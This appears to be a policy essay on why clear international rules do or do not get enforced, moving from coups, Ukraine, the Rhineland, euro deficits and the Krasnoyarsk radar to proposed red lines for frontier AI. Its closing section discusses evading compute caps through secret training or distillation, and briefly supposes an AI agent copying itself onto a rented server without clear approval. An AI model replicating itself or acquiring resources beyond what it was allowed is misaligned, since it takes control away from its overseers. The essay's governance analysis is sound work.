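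Clarity still seems to make some difference. Presidents who openly seized parliament's powers met stronger protests than those who rigged a local election, though all were incumbents. Guatemala's president also lost office within about a week, before other governments had much time to impose sanctions. But the table has only a few cases, and Brazil was far more powerful than Paraguay.

A better test is to look at governments that have no reason to fear a coup themselves. On the politics site Good Authority, Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman describe their study of the sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed on authoritarian states to promote democracy. The overthrow of an elected leader raised the probability of sanctions in a given year by 50 percentage points. Fraudulent elections raised it by less, and self-protection can't explain the difference.

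The academic version of the study, von Soest and Wahman's *Not all dictators are equal*, found that Western governments were more lenient towards countries that sided with them internationally, especially when the trigger was a "weaker" one, such as a controversial election. Egypt held a series of implausible elections under President Mubarak without facing sanctions, while Zimbabwe was sanctioned for its rigged vote of 2002. Western governments apparently had less room to protect a friendly country after a coup. This is some of the best evidence that a clear breach limits the excuses of governments that would rather not act.

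The comparison between coups and election fraud is not conclusive, because a coup against an elected leader may also do more harm than one more fraudulent election in a country that was already a dictatorship. *Between democratizing, stabilizing and protecting incumbents* (Hohlstein 2022) finds that regional organisations respond more decisively to coups that do more damage to democracy and pose a greater risk to the region. American law has also long required the government to cut off aid after a military coup against an elected leader, so some of the American response was automatic, as it was after India's nuclear tests.

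Incumbents can also decide which breaches will be clear. A third term is about as easy to recognise as a coup, and an organisation could ban presidents from serving more than two. When African governments were drafting their charter on democracy, Corda writes, Uganda and other states vetoed explicit wording on term limits, and the final text was vague. West African leaders considered a two-term limit in 2015 but dropped it when Gambia and Togo objected. The AU is therefore silent about third terms partly because some of the governments that would have had to obey a clear rule blocked it.

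The AU now also defends rulers who came to power by breaking its ban on armed takeovers. In August 2026 soldiers in Niger mutinied against General Tiani, who had overthrown the elected president three years earlier and still held him prisoner. New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026) reports that the head of the AU Commission condemned any attempt to take power by force. This is consistent with a flat ban that applies whoever is in charge, but also with the AU protecting whoever currently holds office.

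### Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022

Russia's two attacks on Ukraine avoid part of this problem, because the violator, the victim and most of the governments that might respond were the same both times. Both attacks also broke the same rule, that a state may not take its neighbour's territory by force. They differed in clarity mainly because Russia disguised the first.

On 27 February 2014 armed men in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea's parliament. President Putin said they were local self-defence groups, and Russia's envoy to the United Nations produced a letter in which Ukraine's fugitive president asked for Russian troops. After a hasty referendum, Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Putin acknowledged a month later that Russian soldiers had taken part. On 24 February 2022 he again avoided the word "war", but the attack was unmistakably Russian, with well over 100,000 troops invading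 from several directions and columns of tanks heading for Kyiv.

| | Crimea, 2014 | Invasion, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First EU and US sanctions on named targets | After 18 days, on a small number of individuals | Same day, on major banks and technology exports |
| Broad economic sanctions | After about five months | Within a week, including a freeze on central bank reserves |
| UN General Assembly vote against Russia's action | 100 for, 11 against, 58 abstaining | 141 for, 5 against, 35 abstaining |
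| Council of Europe | Suspended Russian parliamentarians' votes until 2019 | Expelled Russia within three weeks |
| Western weapons for Ukraine | Almost none at first | Large deliveries within days |

Countries imposed sanctions on Russia faster in 2022 than in 2014, and the sanctions were broader and cost those countries much more. Switzerland, which in 2014 had only tried to stop Russia from evading other countries' sanctions, adopted the EU's measures within four days of the invasion.

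Disguise probably explains only a small part of the difference. Western governments soon saw through it, and the G7 had condemned Russia by 2 March 2014. The unmarked uniforms may have had more effect on the Ukrainian troops in Crimea, who hesitated and hardly fought. As a result, Russia had control before anyone else could decide what to do. The uniforms also gave reluctant governments a reason to wait for more information.

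Russia openly annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014, but the EU at first limited itself mostly to travel bans and asset freezes. It imposed sanctions on Russian finance, oil technology and arms only at the end of July. Two weeks earlier, a missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed forces had brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. The EU was already considering tougher measures, but those deaths seem to have moved European governments more than the open annexation had.

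Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, both times after similar referendums. In the General Assembly, 143 countries voted to condemn the 2022 annexation, 43 more than had supported the resolution on Crimea. The two annexations were equally public, so something other than openness must explain the extra votes.

Scale is the most obvious difference between the two cases. Russia took Crimea in 2014 with very little bloodshed. In 2022 it tried to capture the capital of a country of about 40 million people, killed thousands within weeks and drove millions of refugees into the rest of Europe. A government that cared only about harm and its own safety would also have done far more in 2022 than in 2014. Ukraine's resistance mattered too, because it gave other countries something to support.

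Western governments were also better prepared in 2022. Russia had surprised them in 2014, but before the 2022 invasion the United States spent months sharing and publishing intelligence about Russia's plans, including the pretexts it might use, so its allies had time to draft sanctions together. This preparation resembles the advance agreement on penalties that Koch and colleagues recommend, and it may have helped the coalition as much as the openness of the attack did.

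The response also looks narrower when measured by sanctions rather than votes. Most of the 141 governments that voted against Russia in March 2022 imposed no sanctions of their own. India abstained and became one of the largest buyers of Russian oil.

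## Why do clear violations go unanswered, and can graded rules do better?

India's government knew that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 but still bought more Russian oil. Sceptics think this is typical. In their view, governments usually know about a breach and agree that it is one, so a clearer rule would change little. The sceptics suggest several causes for the inaction that follows, and a clear rule addresses some of them better than others.

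### States that are not in danger

A state that the violator does not threaten has little reason to help enforce an agreement. Roberts points out that this mattered less when arms control was mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, because Soviet cheating could threaten the survival of the United States, which also had to respond to it. In a treaty with more than a hundred members, a violation may endanger only two or three of them. Harald Müller, a German arms control scholar, had made a similar argument in *Compliance Politics* (2000).

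The classic case is the Rhineland. The Versailles Treaty barred German troops from German land west of the Rhine and within 50 km east of it. Germany accepted the ban again at Locarno in 1925, this time willingly, and Britain and Italy promised to help France and Belgium against a flagrant breach. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent roughly 20,000 soldiers into the zone and announced it to the German parliament. Within two weeks the Council of the League of Nations found that Germany had broken both treaties, but nobody imposed sanctions.

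Britain was not in immediate danger, and many British politicians thought Germany was entitled to station troops on its own land. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, had already considered giving up the demilitarized zone as part of a wider settlement. According to the French foreign minister, the British prime minister told him that Britain could not accept even a one-in-a-hundred chance of war.

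The explanation fits France less well because the zone protected it directly. But French generals greatly overestimated the German force, an election was weeks away, and ministers would not act without Britain. Koch and colleagues think early military action might have kept the Rhineland demilitarised, though it would not have ended Hitler's rearmament elsewhere.

Although the ban on German forces in the Rhineland was clear, the Locarno treaty did not clearly oblige its guarantors to respond to a breach. Each had to help at once only if it was satisfied that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary. Britain could therefore agree that Germany had broken the ban but deny that it had to act. Drafters can make the duty to respond as clear as the ban, but a government unwilling to fight over the Rhineland would probably have found another reason not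 to act.

The best reply to the sceptics is that a state in no danger from a breach may still value the treaty. Roberts warned in 2001 that if Iraq and North Korea both got away with their violations, others would conclude that arms control was a paper tiger. Governments might explain away one failure as a special case, but not two. He also thought that global treaties had helped create the will to impose harsh terms on Iraq in 1991. But the damage from an unpunished breach is spread over many members and many years, so each member can leave others to protect the treaty.

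### When the violator is too strong

The members of the euro agreed to keep their government deficits below 3% of GDP. The number was fairly arbitrary. Guy Abeille, a French budget official, later said he and a colleague had come up with it in less than an hour in 1981, when President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule. By 2003 the limit was famous, and Germany had insisted on a pact that backed it with a series of warnings and eventually fines of up to 0.5% of GDP.

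Portugal was the first to exceed the limit under the pact, in 2001. The EU's finance ministers began proceedings against it the next year, and it cut its deficit, partly with one-off measures. Then Germany and France exceeded the limit too, and by 2003 both had deficits of about 4%. That November the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the ministers to take the last step before sanctions. Germany and France could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. The Commission failed to get the majority it needed, and the ministers suspended the proceedings. The EU's court annulled the suspension in 2004 but did not force the ministers to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 governments rewrote the pact to allow more exceptions.

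Nobody seriously disputed that the two deficits were over 3%, so uncertainty about the facts cannot explain the decision. France and Germany were harder to discipline than Portugal. Some ministers may also have been lenient because they expected their own countries to break the rule soon. Portugal is an imperfect comparison, though, because it complied before the ministers had to consider a fine.

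Reformers tried to reduce the influence of powerful members by changing who has to assemble a majority. Since 2011, some penalties that the Commission proposes take effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against them within ten days. This resembles the procedure that restored sanctions on Iran, in which a veto could not stop the penalty. But the Commission still has to propose the penalty, and in 2016 it recommended cancelling fines for Spain and Portugal. The ministers agreed. When a reporter asked that year why the Commission had been flexible with France, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it was "because it is France".

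Changing the voting rules can help when a violator's allies are blocking a penalty that most members want. It helps much less when most members do not want to confront the violator, and nobody has found treaty wording that solves the problem of a violator that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Avoiding the word

A government may refuse to use a word that would oblige it to act. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The Genocide Convention of 1948 commits its parties to preventing and punishing genocide. On 1 May, more than three weeks into the killing, a Pentagon discussion paper warned officials to be careful with the word "genocide" because a finding of genocide could commit the US government to "actually 'do something'".

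American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, and then said only that "acts of genocide" had occurred. In June a reporter asked the State Department's spokeswoman how many acts of genocide it took to make a genocide, and she said she was not in a position to answer. The Security Council had by then cut the United Nations force in Rwanda from about 2,500 soldiers to 270. Its statement of 30 April borrowed language from the Convention's definition of genocide but left out the word.

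Something similar happened after the Egyptian army removed President Morsi in 2013. Under the American law on coups, Egypt stood to lose most of its aid, including $1.3 billion a year for the military. Washington wanted to keep its influence with the army and protect Egypt's peace with Israel. The Obama administration did not decide whether a coup had taken place, because it concluded that the law did not require it to.

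These cases are a serious problem for the idea that clear rules leave reluctant governments no excuse. As with the Vela flash in 1979, a government that would have to punish a breach has a reason not to confirm that one occurred. In the two-witness model, a state that calls something a coup tells the others what it has seen and that it is likely to act. If every state keeps quiet to avoid the duty to punish, they lose that signal and joint action becomes harder, even though they all watched the same events on television.

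In the case of Rwanda, the word "genocide" probably mattered less than officials feared. State Department lawyers advised in May 1994 that using it would have no particular legal consequences, though it might increase the pressure to act. Ten years later Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that genocide had taken place in the Darfur region of Sudan, but added that "no new action is dictated by this determination". The governments that avoided the word in 1994 did not want to send troops, and would probably not have sent them even if the Genocide Convention had never existed. The word is also hard to apply early, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part.

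A more practical reply, based on the Egyptian case, is that the power to declare a breach may be safer with a body that does not have to bear the consequences. The African Union could suspend Egypt more easily because its members were not the ones paying the army. But the governments that do have to bear the consequences may ignore the body's finding if they can.

### Just below the line

Critics of red lines also object that a line seems to permit everything short of it. Economists can look for this effect in euro members' budgets because deficits are measurable. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), by Caselli and Wingender of the International Monetary Fund, estimated what European deficits would have been without the 3% limit. It found that the limit made both large deficits and surpluses less common and left more governments close to 3%.

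So the limit restrained some governments and may have made others less careful. Suppose that five countries would have run deficits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6% without the limit. If the limit moves them all to 3%, two run larger deficits, but the average falls from 3.4% to 3%. A limit can therefore do more good than harm even if it encourages some countries below it to borrow more. The bunching also shows that governments took the limit seriously, despite what happened in 2003, since they would otherwise have had no reason to gather just below it.

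Part of the improvement in official deficits came from accounting. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?*, found that the EU's rules led governments to shift borrowing into transactions that add to debt but don't appear in the official deficit. A precise limit makes such evasion attractive because a government knows exactly how much borrowing it needs to hide.

A flat ban also leaves some acts just outside it. Assad could kill people with ordinary bombs without crossing Obama's red line, but he had been doing so long before the line existed, so it is hard to say that it encouraged him. The danger of seeming to permit such acts is probably greater when they are close substitutes for the banned one. A country that may enrich uranium but not own nuclear weapons can legally get most of what it wants, whereas a ruler who may not use gas has only weapons that work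 differently.

### When publicity backfires

States seem to need to know about a breach, and know that the others know, before they can punish it together. But Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing a breach can also lead other states to commit violations. A government that learns how many others are cheating may expect less disgrace if it cheats too, which they call the pessimism mechanism. It may also cheat to protect itself against a particular country that has cheated, which they call the threat mechanism.

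Their model has an enforcer, a violator and another member that cannot see the violation for itself. The enforcer can see it and must choose whether to reveal it. The enforcer reveals the violation if exposure and pressure will make the violator give up, which reassures the other member, or if the other member would keep the rule anyway. The enforcer hides the violation only when it cannot reverse it and expects the other member to follow the violator's example.

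A rough calculation, simpler than theirs, shows the trade-off. Suppose a second country has a 50% chance of breaking the rule if the enforcer exposes a breach but fails to reverse it, and a 10% chance if the enforcer keeps quiet and lets the first violation continue. Silence then leads to 1.1 violations on average. Exposure leads to an average of 1.5 if it fails to reverse the breach and none if it succeeds, so the enforcer does better by exposing the breach only if the chance of reversing it is at least 27%.

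Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 secret nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. They found that the United States obscured what it knew in five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990). In all five, officials thought that the country was unlikely to give up its programme and that other countries might respond by starting their own. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote about Israel in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and that countries as far away as India and Japan might lose interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

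The United States behaved differently when it expected pressure to work. In 1975 it learned that South Korea, which depended on American protection, was moving towards a nuclear bomb. US officials told possible nuclear suppliers and leaked the story to the press, and South Korea suspended the programme the following year.

An obvious alternative explanation is that the United States kept quiet to protect its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that neither India nor Iraq was an ally, and that the United States did expose the programme of South Korea, a close partner. Their argument about Iraq is weaker than it looks, because the United States favoured Iraq over Iran in the 1980s and played down Iraq's use of gas. The documents show that officials worried other states would copy the violators, but not how much this worry added to their other reasons for keeping quiet.

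Publicizing a clear breach is most useful when a response is likely to follow. If nobody responds, every government knows that the breach went unanswered, and knows that the others know it too. Flat bans may be especially vulnerable to this, because under a graded standard such as "adequate safeguards" a government can tell itself that an unpunished breach was not really a breach.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that concealment has drawbacks. If members know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect violations that do not exist and take precautions against them. The discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 war was one reason governments gave international inspectors more power. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international body may get more information if it can keep some of it confidential, because governments worry about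 revealing their intelligence sources or commercial secrets. Confidentiality would help inspectors learn about a breach, but they would eventually have to share their conclusion to get states to act together.

### Small penalties for small breaches

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. She noticed that these communities usually had graduated sanctions, with penalties that started low and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of repeats. In some Japanese villages, a person caught taking plants from the common land out of season might owe the guard some cash and sake. Someone who kept doing it could eventually be excluded from the commons or even banished from the village.

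A small fine does not deter much on its own. Ostrom thought most people would keep the rules as long as they believed most others did, and a small fine was enough to show a neighbour who broke them that somebody had noticed, and everyone else that the rules were still in force. It also allowed for a farmer who took extra water in a desperate year and would not make a habit of it.

The deterrence algebra in the first section shows why small penalties might work better than large ones. If a response to a detected breach is only 10% likely, it has to inflict an extra loss of about ten times the gain to deter the breach. If the response is 90% likely because it is easy to impose, an extra loss of about a quarter of the gain is enough. A government that fears a crisis with France might agree to a modest fine that applies to everyone.

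But a smaller penalty lowers the punishment cutoff, and so makes coordination easier, only if it reduces the loss from acting alone by a larger proportion than the gain from acting together. The earlier embargo that needed both neighbours had a cutoff of 3/5. An embargo a tenth the size, with a tenth of the effect, would have the same cutoff. If the loss and the gain were both 1, for example, the cutoff would be 1/2.

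The EU has tried to apply the same idea. Its 2011 reforms introduced penalties of 0.2% of GDP, which ministers still found too large to impose on Spain or Portugal in 2016. In 2024 the EU reduced the fine to no more than 0.05% of GDP for each six months of inaction, partly in the hope that governments would be more willing to impose it. The record before 2024 suggests finance ministers are less willing to fine one another than Japanese villagers were. Ostrom's villagers lost something themselves whenever a neighbour cheated, and they met constantly.

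Graduated penalties are also unsuited to some violations. A community can survive many small thefts of water before expelling the thief, but there may be no second chance after the first nuclear attack. And a violator who knows the first penalty is small may accept it and continue, as a salami tactician would.

The clarity of a rule and the size of the penalty are separate choices, so none of this is really an argument against flat bans. A treaty can ban every instance of an act and still begin with a mild penalty. A mild first penalty might have helped in Egypt, where under the law the administration had to either stop most of the aid or pretend not to know what had happened. In October 2013 it did take a middle course, withholding some aircraft, tank parts and missiles, along with $260 million in cash, while still refusing to say "coup". It released the weapons in 2015.

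### Managing or punishing?

Some scholars think penalties, large or small, are usually the wrong tool. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally keep their agreements and that violations are often not deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or skill to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed since it signed. On this view, the sensible response is to find out what went wrong, settle disputes about meaning and offer help. Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance, not perfect compliance.

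The Chemical Weapons Convention gave the United States and Russia a clear deadline of April 2012 to destroy their stockpiles. Both missed it because the work was slow, dangerous and expensive, and few people thought they were planning to keep the weapons. The other members let them continue and required regular reports. Sanctions would not have sped up the destruction, which Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

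Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but doubt that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. They give the example of a school board that cuts its orchestra's rehearsals by 75% and finds that the orchestra makes no more mistakes than before. The board may conclude that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra has switched to easier music. Similarly, if states cannot enforce demanding agreements, they may sign only those that require little more than they would have done anyway.

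Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries to show why demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, each country would charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each can temporarily gain more by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If the only punishment is a return to high tariffs, two periods of it are enough to support a cut of 5%. Even a permanent return can support a cut of only about 37%, so deeper cuts would need some other penalty.

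They find the same pattern in real agreements. The first American-Soviet limit on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze launchers at existing levels when the United States was not building more, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. A later treaty would have allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The new rules made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it.

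Downs and colleagues also doubt that most violations are innocent. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 was the most ambitious arms agreement of its time and had severe compliance problems. One Japanese cruiser, for instance, was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Downs and colleagues also mention two American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, when the limit for such ships was 33,000. That example is less damning because the Americans relied on another clause, which let navies add 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. It looks more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe.

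Their argument has a weakness too, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. This makes it easy to decide afterwards that a treaty with good compliance must have asked for little. Downs and colleagues admit that the arms reductions agreed around the end of the Cold War were deep and had hardly any provisions for enforcement. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system made these cuts easier than they look, which is plausible but hard to test.

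The two approaches also work together in practice. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, that it could not stop producing the banned chemicals on time. The other parties restricted Russia's exports of these chemicals, and donors paid to close the factories, which shut in 2000. Russia needed the money, but the other parties also had benefits they could withhold.

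The choice between clear and graded rules depends largely on which breaches people expect. Management suits rules that governments may break by accident or through poverty, and many of those are graded standards. It is less suited to a ban on chemical weapons, since a lack of administrative capacity rarely explains a sarin attack on a town.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lets us compare these ideas in a single case, because the breach was fairly clear and the Soviet Union eventually undid it. The receiver building was about 80 metres high and 150 metres long, far too large to hide. According to the Russian accounts that Koch and colleagues cite, Soviet officials expected the Americans to find it and treat it as a technical violation. They had considered a legal site further north, at Norilsk, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive.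 Some Pentagon officials suspected instead that the radar was meant to help run an illegal nationwide missile defence.

On either account, the Soviet government knew it was breaking the treaty, but ambiguity gave it an excuse. The treaty did not limit radars for tracking satellites, because the Soviets had refused an American request for a say in where such radars went. Moscow claimed that this radar was for tracking satellites. But a satellite-tracking radar should point upwards, and this one faced the horizon. Even critics of the Reagan administration found the claim unconvincing, although some argued that the radar would not violate the treaty until it was switched on.

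The dispute's outcome gives more support to Chayes and Chayes. The United States never punished the Soviet Union specifically for the radar, and Koch and colleagues found no sign that it considered economic sanctions. The Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the treaty, but the State Department objected and President Reagan never did so. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of an unratified missile treaty, in response to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed a new one nine months later. The United States did, however, raise the radar repeatedly at the highest level for six years.

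But this involved more pressure than the cooperative problem-solving that Chayes and Chayes recommend. The treaty's commission for such disputes made no progress, because neither side's delegates could depart from official policy. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, and in 1988 the Americans said that they could not conclude one while the radar stood. They relaxed this condition only after the Soviets had admitted the violation and promised to dismantle the radar. Delaying a treaty is a penalty, though a mild one, and it probably would have mattered less to Gorbachev's predecessors, who cared less about good relations with Washington.

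The clarity of the rule seems to have helped most with the bargaining. From 1985 Moscow offered to stop work on the radar if the Americans stopped work on two of their own, in Greenland and England. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to remove the equipment if the United States promised not to leave the treaty, and then offered to turn the site into an international space centre. Each offer would have left some of the structure standing. The Americans could give each offer the same answer, that the radar was illegal where it was, until Gorbachev dropped his conditions. After the Soviet Union collapsed they were more relaxed, and in 1992 they agreed in principle that Russia could turn part of the radar into a furniture factory.

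Only one government had to keep refusing those offers. Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that America's allies, if they had been parties to the treaty, would have consistently demanded the radar's removal for more than six years. Several would probably have settled for the space centre.

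## Is there a natural line in frontier AI development?

The Americans could refuse every Soviet compromise over Krasnoyarsk because the treaty specified where such a radar could stand. Governments that wanted to restrain frontier AI would need a rule about as simple, but AI development has no obvious line on which to base one. Developers make AI systems more capable by adding chips and data and by improving algorithms, and they can do any of these a little at a time.

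The earlier cases suggest four tests for a possible line. The forbidden act should differ in kind from what remains legal, as nuclear weapons seem to differ from conventional ones. Several states should be able to detect a breach without relying on an accuser's word. It should be hard for a violator to approach the line by small steps. Finally, the line should stay close to the danger as methods change. Nuclear negotiators could largely take this last condition for granted. The plutonium needed for a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki has fallen by perhaps half since 1945, whereas the computing needed to train a given AI model may halve in less than a year.

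### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They chose to limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance.

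Some existing laws use training compute too, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, any training | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| MIRI draft, further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Ban |
| MIRI draft, new training | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
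| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer must report serious incidents; the largest must publish a safety framework |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore be illegal under the draft, presumptively risky in Brussels and outside the Californian law.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rules by accident.

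Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest this threshold because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. It was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. Powers of ten are easy to remember, but governments and drafters already have several to choose from. Like Schelling's players who had a map with many crossroads and no single house, they have no obvious choice.

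Scher and colleagues argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over the meaning of words. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Its history is less reassuring than they suggest, because the number prevented an argument about wording but left plenty of room for one about measurement. The two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists disagreed, because estimates from distant instruments could be wrong by about a factor of two.

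Training compute has a similar weakness, because developers often do not publish it and outsiders have to estimate it. If each government's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, each step of the unravelling in the two-witness model would raise the working limit by about 29%, and nine steps would raise it almost tenfold.

The draft handles this well for declared training. A developer would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate before any run above 10²², and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The two most important governments would then see the same evidence.

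Secret training is harder to catch. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. But a centre of that size, working at half its rated speed, could reach the banned level in less than two and a half days, and one with 1,000 chips could do so in a little over three weeks. Other states would have little time to catch the violator training, so they would have to find its undeclared chips instead. This is why the draft has long rules on registering, moving and even destroying chips.

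### How the danger moves below the cap

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without exceeding the cap. To give the same protection after four years, the limit on chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one, roughly the capacity of a good home computer.

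The average rate also hides sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. The estimate is from 2024, so it does not include any acceleration from AI systems that help invent better algorithms.

One of the draft's two answers is to let the treaty's technical body lower the limits. Its head could lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need approval from both the United States and China. This would keep the limits closer to the level at which AI becomes dangerous, but it would be hard for a tradition like the one Johnson saw in nineteen years of nuclear non-use to form around a limit that changes every year or two. Each revision would also give reluctant members a chance to bargain.

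The other answer is to restrict research. The draft's restrictions include methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". Inspectors would have to judge what counts as dramatic, so this is a graded standard. A seemingly precise number would depend on this standard to remain useful.

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, also makes more capability available below the cap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text. A model with 30 billion parameters that learned from a trillion fragments of a stronger model's writing would need about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the banned amount, even if training the stronger model had taken 10²⁶. Developers would have many stronger models to learn from, since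 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their owners had released them for anyone to download. Inspectors could still refuse to approve the training, because runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, but the protection would then come from the inspectors' list rather than the cap.

Finally, a developer can get more from a model after training by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. The draft defines training as a process that changes a model's parameters, so it does not count this compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at length before they answer. They would solve it by stopping training before anyone has a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use,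 which would require much more invasive measures. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those they had in mind, so their solution has become harder to apply.

### A dangerous capability

A limit on what AI systems can do would track the danger more closely than a limit on compute. The usual proposal is to draw the line at automating AI research, because AI systems that could improve AI might set off a rapid feedback loop. Scher and colleagues want development to halt before anyone builds such a system.

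This sounds like a difference in kind, and it may reflect a real threshold. To simplify, suppose that making AI researchers 1% better leads them to a further improvement of more than 1%. Progress would then accelerate by itself, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows when each split atom splits more than one other. If the further improvement were less than 1%, the effect would fade. Physicists can calculate a critical mass of plutonium, but nobody can reliably measure how close AI research is to its threshold, so a laboratory might pass it without noticing.

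The observable changes are gradual. Before the draft appeared in 2025, some large technology companies had already reported that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. If AI systems did 20% of a laboratory's research tasks one year, 40% the next and 60% the year after, the laboratory's government could say each time that the systems were still only helping. Other governments would struggle to choose a percentage as the limit, and would find it even harder to check whether a laboratory had passed it.

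The other members would also find it hard to detect a breach themselves. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but a foreign government cannot test a model it does not have. Even a fair test can understate a model's abilities if the testers do not know how to draw them out. Under the draft, the technical body would test new models securely and keep the details secret by default, though it could share summaries. Secrecy makes sense because the results could help someone build a dangerous system. But the other members would then have to take the body's word, and its verdict would coordinate their response only if they trusted it as Hadfield and Weingast's buyers trust their institution.

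A capability limit, like a red line against nuclear tests, is also crossed only after the dangerous capability exists. The delay may matter more for AI, because a country that has tested a bomb still has to build more of them, whereas a company that has trained a dangerous model can copy it almost for free. The extreme case is the draft's definition of superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, since no government would want to wait for proof that a system met it.

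### Banned uses and behaviours

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the UN General Assembly, asking governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) lists ten Nobel prize winners and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the group.

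*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on an OECD website, describes two kinds of prohibition. Some would restrict how people use AI, for example by banning its use for mass surveillance, social scoring or impersonation. Others would restrict the systems themselves. Developers would have to design them so that they never help anyone make a biological weapon, whatever the user tries.

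Bans on particular uses of AI come closest to "no gas". A rule that no AI system may decide to launch nuclear weapons separates two different situations, and it would remain relevant however developers trained the system. But other states could hardly tell from outside whether a country had obeyed it. The other examples are less clear-cut. Surveillance becomes "mass" by degrees, and people use AI to impersonate others so often that no coalition could respond to every case. Many of these uses also harm a government's own citizens rather than its neighbours, who would have the usual reasons not to intervene.

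For behaviours, the essay contrasts a ban on "power-seeking" with a ban on self-replication. An AI system that asks for more computing power might be seeking power or just doing its job. Copying itself without human approval is easier to identify, but some cases are still unclear. If a user tells an AI agent to keep a website running, and the agent rents a second server and starts a copy of itself there, the user's instruction might or might not count as approval. The essay recommends describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them. This is sensible, and it might give states a few extreme cases that they could all condemn.

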